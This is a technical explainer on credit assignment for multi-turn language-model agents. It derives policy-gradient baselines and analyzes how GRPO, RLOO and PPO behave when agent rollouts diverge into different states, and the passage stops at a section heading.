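# Credit assignment for multi-turn language-model agents whose rollouts do not share states

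## What does a group baseline do, and what does it assume?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions led to a later result. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The problem is acute for language-model agents because they search the web, run code or move through a simulated house over many turns, and often receive only a single score at the end.

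A group baseline turns that score into a training signal with little computation. The trainer has the model attempt the same task several times and averages the scores. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Researchers first used the method on language models for single answers, such as chat replies and solutions to math problems, where every attempt responds to the same prompt. An agent's attempts also start from the same prompt, but after the first turn they have usually received different tool outputs and are in different situations.

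### The agent as a sequential decision problem

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The agent receives a task description. At turn $t$ it is in a state $s_t$ and writes a whole response $a_t$ as its action. The environment (a tool, a website, a simulator) returns a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$; this step is the transition. A rollout, written $\tau$, is one complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final reward. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses, where $\theta$ is its weights.

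Suppose an agent is told to buy a pair of shoes. Its first action is a search query, and the shop's page of results is the transition. Some turns later it clicks "buy" and gets a score for the purchase as its reward, with all earlier rewards being zero.

The same rollout can also be divided into tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) describes the state at the token level as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. At the turn level, the action is a full response, and the agent may not see the environment's full state. A single number at the end of a rollout has to cover every turn and token in it. Zhang puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

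### From a reward to a gradient

For the derivation, let $s_t$ be the full history: everything the model has seen and written so far. The probability of a rollout is a product of the model's choices and the environment's replies:

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Training should raise the expected total reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta\,\nabla\log P_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ is the expectation of $R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $\rho$ and the environment's transition probabilities do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

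$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

In REINFORCE, the trainer runs the agent, records the reward, and raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to that reward. This requires no model of how the tools work. Tool output contributes no term of its own to the estimate, because the policy did not choose it.

The estimator is right on average but noisy, and two changes make it less so. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return from turn $t$ onward, $G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, can replace $R(\tau)$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks distant rewards. With a single final reward and $\gamma=1$ this changes nothing: every turn has the same return. The other change is to subtract a baseline $b_t$:

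$$\hat g=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(G_t-b_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If every rewarded rollout scores 10 or 11, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of every action it samples, and it needs many samples to favor the actions that lead to 11. With a baseline of 10.5, it immediately raises the probability of actions from rollouts that scored 11 and lowers the probability of actions from rollouts that scored 10. Subtracting the baseline $b_t$ does not change the expected gradient, provided $b_t$ does not depend on the action being evaluated (the next section gives the proof).

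Which baseline is good is a separate matter from which baselines are allowed. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, work with three quantities, here in their undiscounted form:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t],\qquad Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t,a_t],\qquad A=Q-V.$$

The value $V$ of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. $Q$ is the expected return from the state once the action is also fixed. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, is positive when the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. Weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, according to the same paper. But $V$ and $Q$ are unknown, and the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

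### Critics, GAE and PPO

One answer is to train a second network, the critic, to predict $V(s_t)$. With a critic the trainer need not wait for the end of the rollout. It can compute the one-step residual

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which measures whether the situation got better or worse over one turn. Using the predicted value of the next state in place of the observed remainder is called bootstrapping. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper, blends predicted and observed returns:

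$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=0$, only $\delta_t$ remains, which has little noise but is affected by every error in the critic. At $\lambda=1$, the sum equals the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so a bad critic adds variance but no bias.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that usually carries such a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on one batch of rollouts without letting the policy run away from the data. Let $w_t$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability at sampling time. PPO maximizes

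$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

Once a good action has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, making it even more likely does not improve the objective. The same is true of making a bad action less likely once its probability has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$ times its earlier value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

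*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for training language models without a critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and compute. The reward also tends to fall only on the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

### RLOO and GRPO

If the trainer samples several responses to the same prompt, their rewards already contain an estimate of the prompt's value. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, take from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, gives each response the mean reward of the others as its baseline. For a group of $G$ samples,

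$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Leaving out sample $i$ keeps the baseline independent of the response being judged. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that training on human preferences should treat a whole response as a single action, because partial responses earn no reward of their own. They also tested bootstrapping from a critic in PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1, so the reduction in noise from GAE did not make up for the bias it added. They attribute this to the stable setting and to the pretrained model concentrating its probability on few tokens, and write that the reduction in noise would justify the bias in a highly stochastic environment. Agents that depend on tools may well be closer to that case, so we would need to test whether the finding holds for them.

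Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) appeared in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. It uses the mean of the whole group, sample $i$ included, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives this same number. The advantage then goes into PPO's clipped objective, token by token:

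$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\right].$$

In this formula $t$ counts tokens and $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$. The last term, a KL divergence, penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. The experiments used 64 responses per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a separate reward model scored each reasoning step and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores still to come. In a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, that version did better than using one reward per response, which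 gives every token equal credit and doesn't require scoring each step.

The 2024 recipe introduced the method but is no longer its standard form. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant, DAPO, which averages over all tokens in the group instead of over each response first, sets separate upper and lower clipping limits, and keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. It also leaves out the KL penalty, as does *AgentMath* (2025), which applies GRPO to whole tool-using rollouts and adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Feng and colleagues consider dropping the standard deviation.

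### One group by hand

Suppose eight rollouts of one task end in three successes (reward 1) and five failures (reward 0). The mean reward is $3/8=0.375$, the variance is $0.375\times0.625=0.234$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.234}=0.484$. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight, which gives a standard deviation of 0.518.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
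| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| GRPO advantage (standard deviation 0.484) | +1.291 | −0.775 |
| GRPO advantage (standard deviation 0.518) | +1.208 | −0.725 |
| RLOO advantage | +0.714 | −0.429 |

If a successful rollout ran for ten turns, every token the model wrote gets +1.291, including those in a turn where it opened the wrong page and had to go back. Tokens the model wrote in a sensible turn of a failed rollout get −0.775.

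The RLOO numbers are exactly $8/7$ times those in the second row, so the choice between the two baselines hardly matters once the learning rate is set. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. For a success rate $p$ within the group, GRPO assigns $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ to a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ to a failure. A single success in a group of eight therefore gets +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65. Feng and colleagues note that this gives very easy and very hard tasks disproportionately large gradients, and they expect the effect to be common in long agent tasks.

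With rewards of 0 and 1 the whole group reduces to one comparison. Write $\psi_i$ for the summed gradient of the log-probabilities in rollout $i$. Without the standard deviation, clipping and length terms, the group's gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{success}}-\bar\psi_{\text{failure}}\big),$$

the average direction of the successes minus the average direction of the failures. At $p=0$ or $p=1$ it vanishes. A group with identical rewards teaches the model nothing, except through the KL penalty if there is one. This is common. At a true success rate of 10%, eight independent rollouts all fail 43% of the time. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that the signal also fades as training succeeds, because the policy comes to solve a given prompt nearly always. DAPO's filter discards such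 groups so that they do not take up room in the batch.

### Why single responses suit the scheme

In single-turn generation, all samples start from one prompt, and only the model acts until the response is complete. Each next state is the previous text plus one token, a transition that Mishra and colleagues model as deterministic. The group mean then estimates the value of the prompt, $V(s_1)$, and the estimate improves as the group grows.

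They call GRPO exact in this setting, which holds when the whole response is treated as one action, as Ahmadian and colleagues argue it should be. The prompt is then the only state in which the model acts, so its value is the right baseline to subtract. If each token is treated as an action, however, the samples reach different states even in a single turn. A partial solution that has just made an arithmetic error has a lower value than the prompt it started from, but the group mean does not reflect the drop. Single-turn work accepts this because it is natural to treat an uninterrupted response as a unit.

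An agent's rollout is interrupted at every turn. Mishra and colleagues observe that computing the advantage at a later turn requires the value of the state at that turn, but the group mean still estimates the value of the first state. In the shopping example, one rollout may be looking at the right pair of shoes, with a 90% chance of success from there, while another is looking at handbags, with a 10% chance. GRPO uses the group mean of 0.375 as the baseline for the next action in both.

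### Three test environments

Most experiments in later sections use a few simulated tasks. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), turns household chores into a text game. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent reads descriptions of the room and replies with commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds of command, including "go to", "open" and "clean". The agent sees only its current location and the effect of its last command, so it must open drawers and cabinets to find things. An episode can last 50 turns and exceed 20,000 tokens, according to Feng and colleagues.

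Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent searches, clicks through result and product pages, and buys something. Only the purchase earns a reward, which ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the product meets. An item of the right type that meets three of four requirements scores 0.75, but only a score of 1 counts as a success.

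Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle is lost, however many moves remain.

### Three things rollouts can share

"The rollouts do not share states" can mean several things, and the remedies in later sections depend on which of them holds.

Rollouts share a *starting state* when they have the same task and begin with the environment in the same condition. Rollouts from a bare prompt always do. With an environment, someone has to load the same Sokoban board or the same house each time, and Feng and colleagues explicitly require this within each group. A live website may change between two attempts. When the starting state varies, the group mean mixes easy and hard versions of a task. If half the rollouts get a board with a 90% success rate and half get one with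 a 10% rate, the expected mean is 0.5, so a routine success on the easy board receives +0.5 instead of the +0.1 it would receive if the baseline were that board's own success rate.

An *intermediate state* is shared when two rollouts reach the same situation after the start, perhaps at different turns and by different routes. WebShop makes this fairly easy because Yao and colleagues gave it a deterministic search engine and deterministic links. The same query always returns the same results, so rollouts diverge only when the model makes different choices. Feng and colleagues report that agents often revisit the same page or room through loops and useless actions. Their method compares the actions taken at such a recurring state, which they call an anchor state. Rollouts can show the same observation while the environment's true states differ, so it matters which of the two is matched. ALFWorld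 returns "Nothing happens" after any failed command, whether the agent is standing at an open fridge or is in the wrong room because its plan got stuck. Matching on that message alone would group situations with little in common.

The strictest requirement is a shared *history*. Two agents may be on the same results page, one directly after its first search and the other after inspecting and rejecting three products. If the model keeps its earlier turns in context, the two agents will choose differently and have different chances of success, even though the shop is in the same condition. How much this matters depends on the agent's design. Feng and colleagues write the policy as a function of the task and the current state. They describe *RAGEN* (2025), another system for training agents, as joining all of an episode's states, reasoning and actions into one long response. In that design,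 the same page recurs far more often than the same history.

The same history also does not guarantee the same environment state. Zhang distinguishes feeding recorded text back into the model from restoring a saved copy of the environment, and gives a counterexample to show why feeding back the text may not be enough. A hidden coin determines which of two actions the agent takes, the visible history is always identical, and the observed reward is always 1. These records fit both a world in which the first action is better by half a point on average and one in which it is worse by half a point, because the reward of the action not taken is never observed. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the rewards can tell the two worlds apart.

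## Is the group baseline still correct once rollouts diverge?

The group mean remains a valid baseline however far the rollouts diverge, because subtracting it does not change the direction of the expected gradient. But at later turns it is a poor estimate of the value of the state the agent has reached, so the weight training gives an action there is usually not that action's advantage. Because of this mismatch, training must average over more rollouts for its updates to point the right way. Papers on training agents sometimes use "bias" for both a change in the expected gradient and this mismatch, which makes a correct observation about noise look like a proof that the method is wrong.

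### Why the expected gradient survives

As in the derivation of the policy gradient, let $s_t$ be the full history at turn $t$. Write $u_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the direction in which the weights must move to make action $a_t$ more likely. Let $b$ be any number that does not depend on $a_t$. Its contribution to the expected gradient at that turn is

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,u_t\mid s_t,b]=b\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

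The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Adding the same bonus to every action therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This also holds when summing over all turns, even if rollouts differ in length, because the history before turn $t$ already determines whether turn $t$ takes place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this multi-turn version for dialogue agents in *SocialRL*, with a baseline that may depend on the state of the conversation.

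Now let $b$ be the leave-one-out mean, which for rollout $i$ is the average reward of the other $G-1$ rollouts. The trainer samples the rollouts independently, so those rewards are independent of the action rollout $i$ takes at turn $t$, and the calculation above applies unchanged. The other rollouts need not visit the same state as rollout $i$, or even a similar one. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show for single responses that each sample may have its own baseline, which may depend on all the other samples. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) states the same condition.

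A baseline cannot depend on anything the action influences, such as the rollout's own reward, its length or the state it reaches next. The value of $s_5$ is a valid baseline for the action at turn 5 but not for the action at turn 4, which helped produce $s_5$. The leave-one-out mean can also be invalid if rollouts affect each other. For example, if two rollouts write to the same live database, an action in one can change the reward of the other, and the mean then depends on the action being evaluated.

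An unbiased baseline does not guarantee good training. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tested several baselines on five classical control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated cheetah run. One was a random number drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the returns, which is unbiased if the draw is independent of the action. Most of the critic-free baselines, including the random one, performed about equally well, and PPO with a critic did much better on every task except pole balancing. The runs with a critic also used a different discount and shorter stretches of experience, so the baseline was not the only difference.

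### What the number at a later turn measures

Suppose the group is large, so that its mean is the value $V(s_1)$ of the starting state, and suppose the only reward comes at the end. The number that training attaches to action $a$ in state $s_t$ is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t,a]-V(s_1)=Q(s_t,a)-V(s_1)=A(s_t,a)+\big(V(s_t)-V(s_1)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the advantage. The second is how much better or worse off the agent already was before it acted. This second term is the same for every action at $s_t$, so by the proof above it averages to zero in the expected gradient, but it remains in the gradient computed from each sample.

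Suppose the first turn of a two-turn task leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one. The agent succeeds 90% of the time from the good state and 10% from the bad one, so the value of the initial state is $V(s_1)=0.5$. The split may come from the agent's own choices or from randomness in the environment, which is the subject of the next section. In the bad state, the policy picks equally often between action *a*, which succeeds 20% of the time, and action *b*, which never succeeds.

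The true advantages in the bad state are $0.2-0.1=+0.1$ for *a* and $0-0.1=-0.1$ for *b*. With the group baseline, the average advantage estimates are $0.2-0.5=-0.3$ for *a* and $0-0.5=-0.5$ for *b*. Both estimates are negative, although the agent should take *a*.

To see how this affects learning, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ (a logit) sets the probability of *a* to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$, both actions have probability one half, and $u$ is $+0.5$ for *a* and $-0.5$ for *b*. Each visit to the bad state gives one gradient sample, $(R-b)\,u$, where $b$ is the baseline. A positive sample makes *a* more likely.

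| Outcome in the bad state | Probability | Gradient with group baseline (0.5) | Gradient with the state's own value (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, success | 0.1 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| *a*, failure | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| *b*, failure | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Mean | | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Variance | | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Both baselines give the same mean gradient, as the proof requires. But with the group baseline, every visit to the bad state moves $\theta$ by the same amount, in the right direction 60% of the time and in the wrong direction 40%. With the state's own value as the baseline, an ordinary failure hardly moves $\theta$, and the rare success moves it a lot. The trainer needs 24 visits to the bad state with the group baseline, and 8 with the state's own value, for the standard error of the averaged gradient to shrink to the size of the mean gradient.

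In the good state, if one action always succeeds and the other succeeds 80% of the time, the group baseline gives them average credit of +0.5 and +0.3, so even the worse action gets positive credit. The variances are again 0.06 and 0.02.

### How large the noise gets

Wang and colleagues derive a general expression for the extra variance. With baseline $b$ in place of the state's value, each turn adds about

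$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,(V(s_t)-b)^2\big].$$

In the bad state this is $0.25\times0.4^2=0.04$, which equals the gap between 0.06 and 0.02. Wang and colleagues use a GRPO variant that averages turn-level rewards instead of using one final score, but the expression has the same form in both cases. It is approximate because it assumes that the contributions of different turns are uncorrelated and that the squared length of $u_t$ is unrelated to how far the return departs from the state's value. The second assumption holds exactly in the example because $u$ has the same length for both actions.

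For language models, the plain mean reward may be far from the best constant baseline, even in single-turn tasks. Han and Hu point out that the constant baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate for a task is an average of rewards, each weighted by the squared norm of the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. This norm grows with response length, which often correlates with reward. By the same reasoning, the value of a state is only approximately the best baseline for that state.

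The extra terms add up over turns. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an upper bound for the simplest estimator, which multiplies the final reward by the sum of all the $u_t$ and subtracts no baseline. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average squared length of $u_t$ stays below a constant $C$, the variance is at most $CH$ for a rollout of $H$ actions. This allows the noise to grow in proportion to the horizon without proving that it does. They also split the error of a batch gradient $\hat g_B$, averaged over $B$ rollouts, into two parts:

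$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g_B-g\rVert^2=\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\frac{V}{B},$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $V$ now stands for the variance of one rollout's estimate. A larger batch shrinks only the second part. The mismatch between $V(s_t)$ and the group mean belongs to that part, so more rollouts can make up for it. The systematic errors that come from bootstrapping with an inaccurate critic belong to the first, and no number of rollouts removes them.

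### The claim that the bias grows with each turn

Mishra and colleagues call GRPO "inherently a single-turn method". They consider an agent that receives a reward $r_k$ at every turn, and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean from the total. Numbering the starting state 1, their formula for the "bias" at turn $h$ is

$$\text{Bias}_h=\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}r_k+V(s_h)-V(s_1),$$

and they write that it "grows linearly with stage $h$".

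The formula is correct for the advantage estimate. With a single final reward, the sum is zero, leaving the offset derived above. But every term in the formula is fixed before the agent acts at turn $h$, since the earlier rewards have already been received and the two values depend only on the agent's current and starting states. The whole expression is therefore a baseline and does not bias the expected gradient. Mishra and colleagues prove this rule for state-dependent baselines earlier in the same paper.

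They also argue that the advantage at a later turn requires bootstrapping from the next state's value, which GRPO cannot do without a critic. But $Q(s_t,a_t)$ can also be estimated by the observed return, which is right on average and needs no critic, as the derivation of REINFORCE in their own paper explains.

It also doesn't follow that the offset grows linearly. With one final reward between 0 and 1, the offset stays between −1 and 1, however long the rollout. With rewards at every turn, the value of the remaining turns falls as past rewards accumulate. For example, if each of ten turns earns one point, $V(s_1)$ is 10. At the start of turn 4, the agent has 3 points and can expect 7 more, so the offset is 3 + 7 − 10 = 0.

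More generally, past rewards plus the value of the current state equal the expected total reward given the rollout so far. The average of this expectation over rollouts is always $V(s_1)$, so the offset averages zero at every turn. The variance of the offset can grow as some rollouts go well and others go badly. For a 0/1 reward with success rate $p$, it cannot exceed $p(1-p)$, the variance of the reward itself.

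Some of the noise in their version comes from past rewards, and the trainer can remove it by using the return from the current turn onward instead of the total return, as Wang and colleagues do. The practical complaint still holds, because a gradient that is correct on average can be too noisy to learn from with the number of rollouts a trainer can realistically run, and some GRPO runs on agents collapse (discussed in the section on turn-level critics).

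### Counting a rollout in its own mean

The proof assumes that samples are drawn fresh from the current policy, that the baseline excludes the rollout being evaluated, and that the advantage multiplies $u_t$ without further processing. GRPO departs from these assumptions in several ways, some of which hardly matter.

GRPO's mean includes the rollout being judged. Its own reward enters the baseline with weight $1/G$, which subtracts $1/G$ of the true gradient and leaves

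$$\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\nabla_\theta J=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that every rollout's reward minus the group mean is $(G-1)/G$ times its leave-one-out advantage, which explains the 8/7 ratio in the earlier worked example. With eight rollouts, the update is 12.5% too short but points in the right direction. Feng and colleagues use the same identity to justify the version of their method that does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant factor, and *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* shows that standardized leave-one-out advantages are identical to GRPO's.

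The factor matters more when it changes from turn to turn. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train models to write and revise GPU code over up to three turns, with a reward after each. They compare a rollout's return from turn $t$ onward with the mean over the $N_t$ rollouts still valid at that turn, so the factor becomes $1-1/N_t$. This is 0.94 with 16 rollouts left and 0.5 with two. If only one rollout is left, its return is subtracted from itself and it contributes nothing. Later turns therefore count for less than they should whenever rollouts end early.

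A leave-one-out mean at each turn removes the problem. In a comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 16 rollouts per task, it produced a higher share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference than GRPO did at every turn. The GRPO run stopped improving after about 200 steps. This is a large effect, given that including a rollout in its own mean causes a change of scale that starts at 6%. Self-inclusion seems unlikely to explain all of it unless many rollouts dropped out before the third turn.

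### Dividing by the standard deviation

For rewards of 0 and 1, this division changes how much each task counts and leaves the direction for any one task alone. Bay and Yearick show that a GRPO update on one group is exactly

$$\sigma\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{success}}-\bar\psi_{\text{failure}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. This is the contrast between successes and failures from the previous section, scaled by $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. However many successes a mixed group happens to contain, the expected difference in parentheses is the same: the gradient of the task's success rate $p$, divided by $p(1-p)$. The expected update is therefore that gradient times a positive number. Nothing in this requires the rollouts to share states.

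In large groups the positive number is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. So GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over tasks instead of the average of $p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The number is 2 for a task with a 50% success rate and 4.6 for one with a 5% success rate. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that extremely easy or hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it.

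Small groups weaken the effect on hard tasks. With eight rollouts per group and a 5% success rate, the expected update is only 54% of its large-group size, because most groups contain no success. Reaching 95% of the large-group size would take 69 rollouts per group.

The reweighting is a fault if the goal is to maximize the average success rate, because GRPO then optimizes the wrong quantity. But GRPO may be preferable if the goal is to solve more of the hard tasks. In a controlled run on 6,000 simulated prompts, it made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, stalled on them.

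With graded rewards such as WebShop's, the direction can shift as well, because the standard deviation depends on the same rollouts whose advantages it divides. Wang and colleagues show that, after rescaling, this discrepancy shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. Small differences in reward can also produce large advantages. If seven rollouts score 0.75 and one scores 0.80, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. Wei and colleagues found that in control tasks with continuous rewards, the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude, and they used Dr. GRPO for their main comparisons on those tasks.

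### Dividing by rollout length

The original GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each response's sum by its number of tokens. That number depends on the actions, so it cannot move outside the expectation as $b$ did. For any quantity $f(\tau)$ that depends only on the rollout,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(\tau)\sum_t u_t\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(\tau)].$$

To see what the update optimizes, we can set $f=(R-b)/|o|$, where $|o|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote and $b$ is held fixed. The update raises the expected advantage *per token*, which is a different objective from the expected reward and can increase even if the policy doesn't succeed more often.

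In the previous section's group of three successes and five failures, without dividing by the standard deviation, each token of a successful rollout gets +0.000625 if the rollout has 1,000 tokens and +0.000156 if it has 4,000. Each token of a failed rollout gets −0.000375 or −0.000094 at the same lengths. The objective therefore favors short successes and long failures, and an agent that repeats itself until it hits the turn limit gets the smallest penalty per token.

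Dividing every rollout by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length, avoids this. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group, which mostly avoids it because every rollout in the group has the same divisor, but that divisor still depends on each rollout's own length.

### Reusing old samples

Trainers often take several update steps on one batch, or keep generating rollouts while the weights change, so the samples come from an older policy $\mu$. Weighting each rollout by $\pi_\theta(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$ restores the correct expected gradient. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving a product of one ratio per token.

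A rollout's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios. Han and Hu note that small discrepancies accumulate along the sequence, so the weights of long agent rollouts can span several orders of magnitude, and a few rollouts then dominate the batch. For example, if every token of a 10,000-token rollout is 0.1% more likely under the new policy, the rollout's weight is about 22,000.

PPO and GRPO weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated the rollouts. This corrects for changes in what the policy chooses in each state, but not for changes in how often it reaches that state. Before clipping, the expected update is therefore the gradient of a surrogate objective. It equals the true gradient while the two policies are the same, but generally differs from it once they diverge. For an agent, the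 updates reflect the pages and tool outputs that the older policy encountered.

The group baseline does not cause this error. With exact token ratios, the weighted $u_t$ still averages zero at every history, so subtracting a leave-one-out mean still adds no bias. Even a fresh batch is slightly off-policy in practice, because the generation and training software can compute different probabilities from the same weights.

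### Clipping

With PPO's clipping, the choice of baseline changes the expected gradient because it can change the sign of a sample's advantage. The upper clipping limit applies when the advantage is positive, and the lower limit applies when it is negative.

If a few update steps on the same batch raise the probability of *a* in the bad state from 0.5 to 0.65, the ratios become 1.3 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the successes of *a* no longer contribute to the gradient, because their advantage is positive and their ratio is above 1.2. The failures of *b* no longer contribute either, because their advantage is negative and their ratio is below 0.8. Only the failures of *a* still contribute, and they push its probability back down.

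| Expected gradient at the new policy | Group baseline (0.5) | State's own value (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | +0.046 | +0.046 |
| With clipping | −0.091 | −0.018 |

Some pull back toward the old policy fits the purpose of clipping, and PPO did far better with clipping than without it in the robotics tests described earlier. But the pull is five times as strong with the group baseline. The difference between $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_1)$, which only added noise to the unclipped update, changes the average update once clipping is applied.

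In this example, the two baselines give advantages with the same sign, because any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 makes successes positive and failures negative. With graded rewards, the signs can differ. Suppose a WebShop agent has reached a state with a value of 0.6, the group mean is 0.8, and the purchase scores 0.7. The advantage is +0.1 if the baseline is the state's value and −0.1 if it is the group mean, and the change of sign also changes which clipping limit applies.

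Han and Hu analyze simpler rules that cap or discard extreme ratios regardless of the advantage's sign. Under these rules, the weighted $u_t$ no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update unless something else compensates. Subtracting the group mean removes the effect of such a constant, but with token-level ratios it leaves a second error, equal to the covariance between the reward and the sum of the weighted $u_t$'s nonzero averages along the rollout. Their remedy is score centering, taken from Marek and Ryabinin, which subtracts the average weighted $u_t$ at each token. The trainer can compute this average exactly because it is a finite sum over the model's vocabulary.

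## What if the environment is random or the rollouts start in different states?

A rollout's reward depends partly on luck. A tool may time out, a page may show old data, or a grader may mark a correct answer wrong. When these accidents differ across rollouts of the same task, differences in reward reflect luck as well as the quality of the decisions. Different starting states have a similar effect, because a rollout that starts from an easier state can score higher than the rest of its group without making better decisions. By the proof in the previous section, neither problem changes the expected gradient, but both add noise to the gradient estimate.

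### How much of the reward is luck?

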